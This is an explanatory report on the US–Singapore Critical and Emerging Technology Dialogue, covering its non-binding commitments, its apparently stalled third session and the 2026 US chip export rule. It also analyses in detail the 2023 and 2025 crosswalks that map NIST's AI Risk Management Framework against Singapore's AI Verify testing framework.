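# The US–Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue and its work on AI governance

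## What the Dialogue is, what it can decide and whether it still meets

The US–Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue (the CET Dialogue, or the Dialogue) is a forum in which ministers and senior security officials from the two countries discuss cooperation on new technologies. It first met in Washington on 12 October 2023 and again in Singapore on 31 July 2024. Artificial intelligence is one of its six subjects. On AI, the two governments have mostly discussed governance, meaning the guidance and tests that organisations use to keep AI systems safe and trustworthy.

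Two agencies and their frameworks come up often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a standards and measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that organizes AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software for testing AI systems against 11 governance principles.

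### From the 2022 leaders' meeting to the launch

The two governments present the Dialogue as a follow-up to a meeting between President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong in Washington in March 2022. In their joint statement (White House, 2022), the leaders said that critical and emerging technologies should foster an "open, accessible, and secure technology ecosystem", and they promised work on supply chains, data governance and wireless networks. They welcomed new bilateral dialogues on cybersecurity and space but did not announce one on technology. They addressed AI separately, under the Partnership for Growth and Innovation, an economic cooperation programme whose new initiatives included "interoperable ethical Artificial Intelligence governance frameworks".

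That programme is older than the Dialogue, and the ministries for trade and commerce run it. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Singapore's trade and industry minister, Gan Kim Yong, signed it in October 2021. A month later, in a statement released by the U.S. Department of Commerce, they announced a framework for periodic meetings of government and industry leaders. Annual meetings followed in October 2022 and June 2023, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the 6th United States-Singapore Strategic Partnership Dialogue* (2024). So the governments had announced work on compatible AI frameworks about eighteen months before the Dialogue existed. The earlier programme produced the first crosswalk, a table that matches items in the AI RMF with items in AI Verify.

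The launch took place during a visit to Washington by Lawrence Wong, then Singapore's deputy prime minister, who gave the opening remarks. Each side had two chairs. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan chaired for the United States together with Seth Center, the acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, who stood in for Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Singapore's chairs were the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, and the minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo. The founding text is a Joint Vision Statement, available as Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2023). In it the governments list six areas of work:

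- artificial intelligence
- digital economy and data governance
- biotechnology
- critical infrastructure and technology supply chains
- defence innovation
- quantum information science and technology

In the opening speech, *DPM Lawrence Wong at the US-Singapore Dialogue on Critical and Emerging Technologies*, Wong (2023) conceded that Singapore was "not quite at that leading edge" of innovation. Its contribution, he argued, was to adopt technology quickly and help build early consensus on common standards, for the wider region as well as for itself. A small country that sees itself this way has an obvious interest in getting its own testing framework recognised alongside an American one.

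The Joint Vision Statement says the Dialogue would "complement and accelerate" existing engagements, including the Partnership for Growth and Innovation. The division between the two is unclear in practice. At the second session, the co-chairs listed semiconductor cooperation among the Dialogue's items but placed the work itself under the Partnership. An item's appearance in a Dialogue text therefore does not show that the Dialogue started or runs it.

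### What happens at a session

Ministers meet for part of a day, the governments issue a joint text, and agencies do whatever work follows. According to the White House fact sheet on the launch, the other US participants included the directors of NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, and the deputy secretaries of commerce and energy. Singapore's included IMDA's chief executive and the chairman of the Economic Development Board. Their attendance matters because they headed the bodies that would have to carry out the AI items. After the government meeting, Teo and the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, co-chaired a discussion with industry on AI innovation and safety at the US Chamber of Commerce.

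The second session had the same format, with Blinken now attending in person alongside Sullivan, Balakrishnan and Teo. Its main text is a fact sheet from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Second U.S.-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2024). The governments also released a Digital Economic Cooperation Roadmap, which they had promised in 2023. The roadmap is an annex to the ministry's *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Joint Press Remarks* (2024). The governments state in the roadmap's AI passage that testing and evaluation should support the objectives of governance frameworks, and they name the AI RMF and AI Verify as examples.

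Neither session's joint text provides for a secretariat, a budget or a procedure for reporting back. In 2023 the governments wrote only that they planned to coordinate with the relevant ministries, agencies and outside stakeholders between sessions. Some items name the agencies responsible and a few have a date, but most have neither a deadline nor a description of the finished product.

The table lists the AI items using the governments' own verbs. "Red-teaming" in the right-hand column means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. AI Singapore is the NSF's Singaporean partner.

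| Subject | October 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the frameworks | "Welcome the completion" of a mapping between the AI RMF and AI Verify | "Expanding" the mapping to generative AI |
| Bilateral group | "Intend to launch" an AI Governance Group | No item |
| Safety and testing | "Resolve to deepen" information-sharing on AI security, safety and trust | "Collaborating" on testing (NIST with IMDA), for instance by "exploring" ways to align their benchmarks and their guidelines for red-teaming; "welcoming" cooperation between the two AI safety institutes, whose scientists "will meet" in September 2024 |
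| International standards | Consultations on standards development (same sentence as above) | "Cooperating" to support standards at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization |
| Research | "Look forward to expanding" collaboration, including between the NSF and AI Singapore | "Exploring" joint grant calls on responsible AI; "convening" an NSF-funded workshop in Singapore |
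| Training | "Commit to establish" a Smart Cities Program on AI for officials from Southeast Asia and the Pacific (listed under infrastructure) | "Supporting" AI development through a training programme for Southeast Asian officials |

The White House's 2023 fact sheet includes one item that is not in the joint text: "exploring" reciprocal certification for American and Singaporean AI professionals.

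### What kind of commitment this is

Diplomats choose such verbs with care, and US practice is a fairly good guide to what they mean. *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, written by the State Department's treaty lawyers and available in an archived copy from 2008, advises negotiators who do not want to create legal obligations to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to use "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a more recent submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, confirms that the United States reserves "shall", "agree" and provisions on "entry into force" for texts meant to bind.

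By that standard, the Dialogue's texts are political statements. The Joint Vision Statement uses "intend" eight times. Neither it nor the 2024 fact sheet contains the word "shall" or a clause on entry into force. The Digital Economic Cooperation Roadmap uses "agree" once, but only to record the two countries' shared opinion that international cooperation has an important role in making trade paperless, which creates no obligation.

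The Joint Vision Statement does, however, freely use "will", which the treaty lawyers also advise against in non-binding texts because, for the United States, the verb does not settle whether a text is binding. The governments also "commit" to several things, and they include no sentence disclaiming legal force, which the same guidance calls potentially useful. These points don't seem enough to change the conclusion, because the US legal test depends on what the parties intended. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a document meant to carry political or moral weight, without being legally binding, is not an international agreement.

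On 31 July 2024, the day of the Dialogue's second session, Blinken and Balakrishnan also signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, which was to enter into force later. The two governments could make a binding instrument when they wanted one, but for AI they issued a fact sheet.

The Dialogue is non-binding, so agencies can use it to exchange test methods or publish a crosswalk without a treaty or approval from Congress. But it cannot do things that require a binding text. In their submission to the International Law Commission, US officials give the examples of dividing up intellectual property from joint work and creating obligations to pay for that work. This limit may be why the governments spoke in 2023 of exploring a separate science and technology agreement, and in 2024 of making progress towards concluding one. A new administration can also let a non-binding arrangement lapse without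 breaching anything, or even announcing that it has done so.

A second difficulty is that most items in the 2024 fact sheet begin with a participle, which can describe something finished, under way or merely hoped for. "Concluding" a defence innovation memorandum refers to a document that officials had signed in May 2024. "Expanding" the mapping to generative AI is harder to date. Balakrishnan told reporters the same day that the institutions "have expanded" it, yet the second crosswalk dates from 2025. The two governments' versions also differ. In October 2023 they jointly wrote that they "intend to launch" an AI Governance Group, while the White House wrote of "establishing" an AI Governance Working Group in its own fact sheet. Readers who saw only the American version could easily have thought the group already existed.

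### The third session

In July 2024 the co-chairs wrote that they looked forward to the next Dialogue "in the United States in 2025". The National Security Council, the State Department and the same two Singaporean ministries were to chair it. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 return no announcement, joint text or press report of a third session, and no statement from either government that it had cancelled or postponed one.

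The lack of an announcement is strong evidence that ministers have not held a third session of the CET Dialogue. Both earlier sessions produced a joint text at once, and publicity was a large part of their purpose. Singapore has also continued to announce other bilateral dialogues. When the annual defence policy dialogue met at the Pentagon on 7 November 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Defence announced it a day later in *Singapore and the US Strengthen Defence Relations Through Strategic Security Policy Dialogue* (2025). The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence that lower-level officials have stopped working together, since they could have kept exchanging drafts and test results without a press release.

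The Dialogue is also no longer mentioned in some places where one might expect it. At their regular strategic dialogue in February 2024, senior foreign ministry officials from both sides welcomed the CET Dialogue's launch and listed all six of its subjects. By June 2025 Donald Trump was president, and Marco Rubio held both posts that had supplied the American chairs, secretary of state and national security advisor. Balakrishnan met Rubio in Washington on 4 June. According to *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Meeting* (2025), published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they affirmed cooperation in critical technologies and AI, and Balakrishnan raised Singapore's concerns about US tariffs. The ministry's account does not mention the Dialogue or a date for its next session.

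A year later, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau visited Singapore and met the Dialogue's two Singaporean chairs separately. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visit by United States Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau* (2026) refers to strengthening "partnerships in new areas" but again does not mention the Dialogue.

### Other channels since 2024

The two countries have still kept in contact on technology, partly in a wider group. On 12 December 2025 Chng Kai Fong, a senior official at Teo's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), attended the US-hosted Pax Silica summit in Washington. The *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) records that Singapore joined the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in a declaration on technological progress and economic security. The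 ministry describes the declaration as non-binding, so it has no more legal weight than the Dialogue's statements.

Bilateral contact became much more intense in November 2026. Teo was in Washington on 12 and 13 November and met Landau and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reports that Teo and Landau discussed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based AI infrastructure company under scrutiny in the United States and under investigation in Singapore since February 2025 over possibly false declarations about server purchases. In its statement on the meeting, the State Department said the two also discussed advancing "shared digital and technology priorities" while Singapore chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027.

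On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, unilaterally filed a legally binding rule on advanced AI chips, which took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the provisions. Exporters now need a US licence to send advanced computing items to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that chips will reach China through those countries. The requirement also covers transfers within each country. Buyers and users with a US headquarters or a US parent company can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A separate control applies worldwide to data centres that provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The public can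 comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The Dialogue was set up to discuss issues like this. In the Joint Vision Statement, the governments promised to use it for "candid and sustained exchanges" on the national security implications of new technology, and at the first session they discussed measures to protect technology. The National Security Council, one of the Dialogue's designated co-chairs, also wrote and directed the rule with the Treasury, according to a BIS press release (BIS, 2026). It is not publicly known whether Singapore had any warning in the meetings of 12 and 13 November.

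Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce, on 17 November. The headline of the broadcaster CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) claims more than the article's summary, according to which the two sides had agreed to work out practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to US technology. Another CNA report, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026), supports the summary. Asked about the state of relations on the same day, Teo said there was still a strong basis for cooperation on a "whole range of areas". Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Teo pointed to the recent meetings with Landau and other US politicians.

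American officials have since spoken more warmly. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a press briefing on 1 December, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). He added that trustworthy entities would keep their access to American technology. CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026) reported him as saying the United States was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new rules. In the published accounts, he did not announce a standard, a body to write one or an exemption for Singapore. Wong, now prime minister, had said on 24 November that Singapore was willing to facilitate US checks on how companies use the chips, but was not there to enforce other countries' export controls.

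In the public accounts, nobody presented any of these meetings, the rule or Helberg's remark as part of the Dialogue. Teo was the only one of the Dialogue's four chairs who took part in the November meetings, and two of Teo's counterparts, Kratsios and Kessler, came from offices that had never chaired it. The subject had also changed, from how to govern and test AI systems to who may buy the chips that run them.

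## How the 2023 mapping between the US and Singapore frameworks works

When the Dialogue first met in October 2023, the mapping between the AI RMF and AI Verify was the only AI item the two governments could present as finished. Work on it had started under the older Partnership for Growth and Innovation. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that NIST and IMDA began cooperating after IMDA released AI Verify in 2022, while NIST was still organising public working groups on the AI RMF.

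### How the two frameworks are built

NIST divides the AI RMF's four functions into 19 categories (six under Govern, five under Map, and four each under Measure and Manage) and those categories into 72 subcategories. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture across an organisation. Map covers the context of a particular system and the people it may affect. Measure covers testing the system and tracking its risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about those risks.

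Each category describes a desired state in one sentence. Manage 3, for instance, reads in full: "AI risks and benefits from third-party entities are managed." NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which contains the whole list, warns that the actions are not a checklist and lets organisations apply only some of the categories.

AI Verify is much closer to a checklist. Each of its 11 principles has "testable criteria". *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), an early design paper from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, defines these as technical and organisational factors that contribute to the principle's desired outcomes. Each criterion has one or more process checks. A process check describes a practice and the documents that would prove it, and the company answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable". The numbering follows this order, so Accountability 9.1.1 is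 the first check under criterion 9.1, which belongs to principle 9.

Three principles also have a technical test, which AI Verify's software runs on the model itself. In 2023 the software worked only with supervised learning models, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). These models learn from labelled examples to predict a category or number, such as whether a borrower will default.

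The table shows the number of criteria and checks in the June 2023 edition, based on the checklist in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023). The last column shows how many of the 19 AI RMF categories have at least one item from that principle listed in the crosswalk.

| Principle | Criteria | Process checks | Technical test | AI RMF categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | 3 | 8 | No | 14 |
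| 2. Explainability | 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 3. Repeatability and reproducibility | 14 | 15 | No | 11 |
| 4. Safety | 6 | 9 | No | 14 |
| 5. Security | 7 | 14 | No | 7 |
| 6. Robustness | 5 | 7 | Yes | 8 |
| 7. Fairness | 9 | 10 | Yes | 13 |
| 8. Data governance | 4 | 4 | No | 8 |
| 9. Accountability | 5 | 8 | No | 15 |
| 10. Human agency and oversight | 5 | 8 | No | 13 |
| 11. Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 1 | No | 8 |
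| Total | 60 | 85 | 3 | |

The two frameworks can't match item for item because NIST organised the AI RMF by the kind of work an organisation does, while Singapore organised AI Verify by the qualities a system should have. For example, fairness is a principle in AI Verify with its own ten checks. The AI RMF has one subcategory for evaluating fairness and bias (Measure 2.11), but other categories cover the policies an organisation needs on bias, the people it should consult and how it responds when bias appears. The fairness checks therefore map to 13 of the AI RMF's 19 categories.

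The frameworks also differ in scope. An AI Verify report covers a single system, while much of the AI RMF concerns the whole organisation. For example, Govern 1.6 covers keeping an inventory of all the organisation's AI systems, and Govern 2.3 covers executives taking responsibility for decisions on risk. A company could therefore document one model perfectly and still have little evidence that it meets either provision.

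### How to read the crosswalk

The crosswalk published by NIST (2023) is a three-page table dated 12 October 2023. Each of its 19 rows lists one AI RMF category on the left and the numbers of the relevant AI Verify items on the right. The table does not explain why an item is included or how much it contributes, and it omits the items' wording, so a reader also needs the AI Verify checklist. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, later combined the two in a 48-page annex, *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024).

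When only one check under a criterion is relevant, the agencies cite that check alone. For example, the entry for Govern 5, on engagement with people affected by or involved in AI, cites Safety 4.5.4, on retraining a model with real outcomes, but not the three neighbouring checks on backup systems and fallbacks. When the agencies cite a whole criterion or a range, every check in it is relevant, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The entry for Map 2, on categorising the AI system, cites Reproducibility 3.1–3.14, which is all 15 checks under that principle.

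The mapping is many-to-many. The row for Govern 4, which is about a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, includes 28 of AI Verify's 85 checks. Accountability 9.1.1, which covers adapting or creating internal structures, procedures and lines of communication, is listed by number under Govern 4 and Govern 5. Five more categories include it by citing all of criterion 9.1 or a range that contains it. The only check on benefits to people, society and the environment appears in eight rows.

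A company that has completed AI Verify can use the crosswalk as an index, looking up an AI RMF category to find which of its own documents are relevant. But the crosswalk only maps to categories, and most of the AI RMF's detail is in the subcategories. Measure 2, for example, has 13 subcategories, on topics as different as privacy, security and the environmental impact of training a model. The crosswalk gives one combined list of checks for all 13, so the reader has to work out which checks apply to each subcategory.

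Some of the matches are also loose. Govern 3 concerns workforce diversity and the division of roles between people and AI systems. Its row includes Human Agency and Oversight 10.2.3, a check on detecting unusual inputs to a model. The row leaves out 10.2.1, on defining the human's role in overseeing the system, which looks like a much better fit. The agencies may have had a reason that the table doesn't give.

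Only one of the 60 criteria, Security 5.2, does not appear in any row. It covers assessing security risk at the start of development, and its single check mentions the AI RMF as an example of guidance a company could follow. The omission was probably an oversight, since the topic belongs in risk management.

The Singaporean side had a bigger gap. Six rows cite items numbered 12.1 to 12.6, under the heading "Organisational Considerations", but AI Verify had only 11 principles and the June 2023 checklist ends at 11.1. The Future of Privacy Forum marked all six as "in development" in the January 2024 annex. Companies using the 2023 crosswalk therefore could not yet read these checks. Judging by the heading, the items were meant to cover the organisation-wide matters that AI Verify lacked. Singapore evidently kept working on them, because the AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), a later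 mapping to an international standard for AI management systems, cites items from the same group.

### An example: buying a model from a vendor

Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model and wants to meet Manage 3, the category that covers third-party risks and benefits. The crosswalk lists four entries for it, with eight process checks in total.

| AI Verify entry | What the lender would document |
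|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1 | An internal policy of following data protection law, and a public privacy notice, which could disclose the vendor's involvement |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | The model's results on a test set chosen by the lender, as a check on the vendor's accuracy claim |
| Data Governance 8.1–8.3 | Checks on data quality; a record of where the data came from, who labelled it and how it has changed; an assessment against data protection rules or industry standards |
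| Accountability 9.5 | Why the lender needs an outside model, and its efforts to learn what data the vendor used, how the vendor evaluated the model and when it performs poorly |

This documentation would give the lender reasonable support for a purchasing decision. The test under 3.13 is especially valuable because the lender does not have to rely on the vendor's claims about the model's accuracy. The data entries would be harder to complete, since the vendor holds the training data and may not want to share it. AI Verify allows for this to some extent. Under 8.2, the lender can document how it manages the risk when the origin of data is hard to establish. Process 9.5 calls for evidence of effort to understand the model, which the lender could arguably provide even if the vendor refused to answer its questions.

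The file has little about the period after the purchase. Manage 3 has two subcategories, one on monitoring third-party resources in general and the other on monitoring the pre-trained models that an organisation builds on. The closest match among the eight checks is a suggestion under 8.1 to keep assessing the quality of the input data. NIST suggests several further steps in the *Manage* section of its voluntary Playbook. The lender would monitor the model's performance, have a contingency plan if the model is critical to its business, give the vendor a way to report newly discovered flaws, and retire the model if its risks exceed what the lender will tolerate.

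Some of this appears elsewhere in AI Verify. Check 3.14.1 covers continuous monitoring of live models, 10.4.1 covers regular reviews, and the checks under 4.5 cover backup systems. The crosswalk lists these under Manage 4 but not Manage 3, so a lender that read only the row for third-party risk would miss them. AI Verify itself has no check that provides a channel for suppliers to report vulnerabilities, though check 5.5.3 provides one for users.

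### Did the crosswalk make the frameworks interoperable?

In two texts from the Dialogue's first session, the Joint Vision Statement and the White House's *Upgrading the U.S.-Singapore Strategic Technology Partnership* (2023), the governments welcomed the completion of a "mapping exercise" but did not mention interoperability or costs.

Singapore's government made bolder claims in its own announcement, MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (13 October 2023). It said that the two countries "have made their AI Governance frameworks interoperable" and that the mapping would reduce companies' compliance costs. The AI Verify Foundation, which oversees AI Verify's development, told companies on its website that the crosswalk would let them use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks.

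Some lawyers overstated what the mapping did. *Fostering Cross Border AI Deployment* (2023), a client briefing from the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, covers it under the heading "AI Standards Equivalency". *Singapore and the US Publish First of Its Kind Interoperable AI Governance* (2023), a post on the legal blog Privacy World, described the result as an interoperable framework, as if the two frameworks had been merged into one.

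The frameworks are interoperable in the sense that someone who knows one can use the crosswalk to find their way around the other. But the crosswalk doesn't make work done under one framework count as work done under the other. Both frameworks are voluntary, and the crosswalk obliges nobody to accept an AI Verify report as proof of anything under the AI RMF. NIST cautions on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists this and other mappings, that inclusion does not imply that either resource "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". That caution is hard to reconcile with the idea that completing AI Verify achieves the outcomes of both frameworks.

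An AI Verify report would also be hard to accept as proof, because AI Verify has no pass mark. In the AI Verify Foundation's sample report, on a mock credit-risk model, the fictional company answers "Yes" to 32 checks, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The model's accuracy falls from 50 to 26 per cent when the software alters the test data. The summary page still shows three out of three technical tests "successfully run", which means only that they finished. The report advises the company to consider improving the model, but leaves the decision to the company. A reader would have to look at the company's answers to judge whether it had met an AI RMF category, because the crosswalk shows only which checks correspond to that category.

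The mapping does not cover the technical tests, arguably the most distinctive part of AI Verify, because the AI RMF comes with no testing software to map them to. A company can still use the test results as evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of Measure 2.11, for which NIST suggests comparing a system's error rates between groups of people. AI Verify's fairness test calculates metrics of this kind.

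### Whether anyone has saved money

The cost claim rests on the sensible idea that a company should not have to test a vendor's model and record the results again for the AI RMF if it has already done so for AI Verify. The same results are relevant to Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage 3. But both frameworks are voluntary, so "compliance costs" is an odd phrase. Savings would go mainly to companies whose customers or head offices want to see both. Those companies would still have to compare their evidence with the AI RMF's subcategories and fill gaps like the ones in the lender's file.

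There seems to be no public evidence that the crosswalk has produced savings, or even that any company has used it. The Singaporean government forecast savings but gave no estimate. The AI Verify Foundation invited organisations to use AI Verify to meet the common outcomes of both frameworks and to share their experience, but reported no results alongside the invitation. Its questions for users cover the model tested, the difficulties they met and how long the testing took, but not the AI RMF or money. Companies rarely publish their internal risk documents, so they may well have used the crosswalk without any public record of it.

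The Future of Privacy Forum is more favourable, arguing that the crosswalk shows practical international cooperation on AI governance to be possible, at a time when the EU, the Council of Europe and national governments were all writing different rules. It says the two governments found a common language for frameworks that looked quite different, and that others could copy the method. This is a good argument, because NIST and IMDA had to compare the documents down to individual checks and agree on every row, which is more than most joint statements on AI involve. The think tank goes too far, however, in expecting the crosswalk to help companies use the frameworks interchangeably across borders and in considering its practical relevance hard to overstate. A lender that followed the crosswalk's entries and relied on AI Verify alone for Manage 3 would have no plan for monitoring the model it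 had bought.

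## How the 2025 mapping for generative AI works

In July 2024 the two governments said they were extending their mapping to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. NIST dates the new crosswalk 28 May 2025, and Teo announced it that week at the Asia Tech x Summit (ATxSummit), a technology conference in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation's *News* page credits "continued collaboration with US NIST" and doesn't mention the Dialogue, but the crosswalk is what the governments had described. The agencies finished it after a change of administration in Washington.

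### What each side had added since 2023

NIST's addition was a companion to the AI RMF, usually called the Generative AI Profile. NIST approved it six days before the Dialogue's second session. The Profile, whose full title begins *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They range from easier access to information on chemical and biological weapons to "confabulation", NIST's word for false model output that sounds confident. The Profile also suggests 212 actions for managing these risks. Each action has a code, such as GV-1.5-002 for the second action under subcategory 1.5 of the Govern function.

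The actions fall under only 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. The public working group that advised NIST had limited its work to four subjects: governance, testing before deployment, the disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (where a piece of content came from and how people have altered it). NIST left the other subcategories for possible later editions. It also advises organisations to keep using the AI RMF alongside the Profile for generative systems.

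Singapore has expanded AI Verify since 2023, when it had 85 process checks and three technical tests. The May 2025 edition of IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 112 numbered checks, five of which are technical tests. Ten of the 112 apply only to generative AI and eight only to traditional AI. Two of the five technical tests are new and cover generative models. For these, a company runs benchmarks and red-teaming exercises with tools such as Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's software for evaluating large language models.

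Much of the new wording comes from NIST. IMDA's outcome for Safety 4.10, on scientific integrity in testing, repeats the AI RMF's subcategory Map 2.3 almost word for word, and Accountability 9.12, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, begins much like Govern 1.6. Dozens of the checks contain phrases from the Profile's actions. IMDA had written a good deal of the American text into its own framework by the time the crosswalk came out, which explains why many rows match closely. A close match is therefore weak evidence that the two countries reached the same view independently.

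### From broad categories to single actions

IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is a seven-page table with one row for each of the Profile's 212 actions, of which 58 are under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

| | 2023 crosswalk | 2025 crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| US side | 19 categories of the AI RMF | 212 actions in the Generative AI Profile |
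| Singaporean side | June 2023 edition of AI Verify | May 2025 edition |
| What a row cites | Single checks, whole criteria or ranges | Single checks only |
| Checks per row | Up to 28 or more | One in 160 rows, two to four in the other 52 |
| Technical tests | Not covered | Cited in 11 rows, all under Measure |

The new format is much easier to use because a reader can judge how well one suggested action matches one check, which was impossible when a row covered a whole category. The table also fixes the gaps from 2023. Every check it cites exists in the published framework, and Security 5.2 now appears in six rows.

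### Two rows read closely

In MS-2.5-003, NIST suggests that organisations "review and verify sources and citations" in a system's output, both before deployment and during monitoring. It links the action to confabulation, which includes inventing references. The crosswalk matches this action with Robustness 6.7.2, where IMDA asks for a policy to "review and verify sources and citations in generated output". As evidence, IMDA suggests automated tools that check citations against outside references, and links between each answer and the passages it came from.

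The match is very close, though IMDA doesn't specify when the checking should happen. The bigger difference is that 6.7.2 has two further parts, under which a company must also record how far it used human expertise to improve the system and track cases where the system comes across as human. These parts correspond to MS-2.5-002 and MS-2.5-004, which the crosswalk also maps to 6.7.2. The company gives one answer for all three parts, so an outsider would have to read its written explanation to learn whether anyone verified the citations.

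The other row starts from GV-1.5-002, on after-action reviews. NIST suggests that an organisation review how it responded to and disclosed an incident, identify gaps and update its procedures. The mapping pairs this with Accountability 9.5.4, which covers incident management as a whole. Its instructions include reviewing and updating the process "at appropriate junctures", but after-action reviews appear only in the list of evidence.

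Check 9.5.4 covers the right topic, but a "Yes" is limited evidence of what a company does. The check has six parts, including the response team's skills, the minimum content of an incident report and the protection of intellectual property. Fifteen NIST actions map to it. A company with a good emergency procedure could answer "Yes" in good faith even if it did not routinely review incidents afterwards.

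Some other rows are plainly worse than these two:

- MS-3.3-001 is about assessing how AI-generated content affects social, economic and cultural groups. The crosswalk cites 11.1.1, which is about the natural environment, although the next check, 11.2.1, covers people and society.
- GV-1.6-002 is about exempting generative AI embedded in other software from an organisation's inventory. IMDA uses that very example in 9.12.1, but the row cites only 5.5.1, on protecting AI assets.
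- MS-2.6-001 is about harm to the health of people who are exposed to violent or sexual material while training a model. The row cites 4.8.1, which is about preventing a system from generating harmful content and has nothing on workers.

The first two look like slips. Four more rows cite fairness checks that IMDA has marked as applying only to traditional AI, though each also cites at least one check that covers generative AI.

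### Where the matches cluster

The table below counts how often the crosswalk cites each AI Verify principle. A row that cites three checks counts three times.

| Principle | Checks in the 2025 edition | Checks cited | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| 2. Explainability | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Reproducibility | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Safety | 17 | 13 | 99 |
| 5. Security | 14 | 13 | 31 |
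| 6. Robustness | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 7. Fairness | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| 8. Data governance | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| 9. Accountability | 16 | 9 | 69 |
| 10. Human agency and oversight | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 11. Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 58 | 274 |

Of the 212 rows, 64 include at least one of just five checks: Accountability 9.10.1, on gathering feedback from users and outsiders (19 rows); Safety 4.9.1 and 4.9.2, on content provenance (16 and 15); Accountability 9.5.4, on incidents (15); and Accountability 9.1.1, on the organisation's AI policy (13). Provenance and incidents rank so high largely because they were two of the working group's four subjects.

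The clustering also shows that NIST lists single steps, while IMDA often combines many steps into one check. For example, MP-3.4-004, on separating tests of human proficiency from tests of the AI, and MG-4.1-001, on working with outside researchers to keep up with good practice, both map to 9.10.1, though a company could do either without the other.

The crosswalk cites human oversight only once, for MS-4.2-004, which is about recording cases where people or other systems override the AI's decisions. The Profile also covers the subject under Govern 3.2, on roles in overseeing AI, where it suggests five actions. The crosswalk maps four of them to the general policy check, 9.1.1. One of the four calls for independent evaluation, and a better match for it would have been check 10.1.1, under which reviewers should be different people from those who train and deploy the model.

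Reproducibility appeared in 11 of the 19 rows in 2023 but appears in none in 2025, although some of its checks would have fit. NIST recommends version control in MS-2.8-003, and AI Verify's check 3.1.1 covers it, but the crosswalk cites the two provenance checks instead. For MS-2.3-002, on testing claims about what a model can do, the crosswalk omits 3.12.1, on testing a vendor's claims about accuracy. A company that used the crosswalk to decide which parts of AI Verify to complete would therefore skip checks that are relevant to the Profile.

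### Who stands behind the table

NIST and the AI Verify Foundation describe the origin of the 2025 mapping differently. On its *Crosswalk Documents* page, NIST lists itself as the provider of the 2023 table and "Singapore / IMDA" as the provider of the 2025 one. The page is for crosswalks submitted by users of the AI RMF. Besides its caution about coverage, NIST states there that a listing does not imply endorsement of the other framework. The AI Verify Foundation also credits IMDA with the release, but describes it as part of joint work with NIST. MDDI had gone further in describing the 2023 mapping, which it called a "joint mapping exercise".

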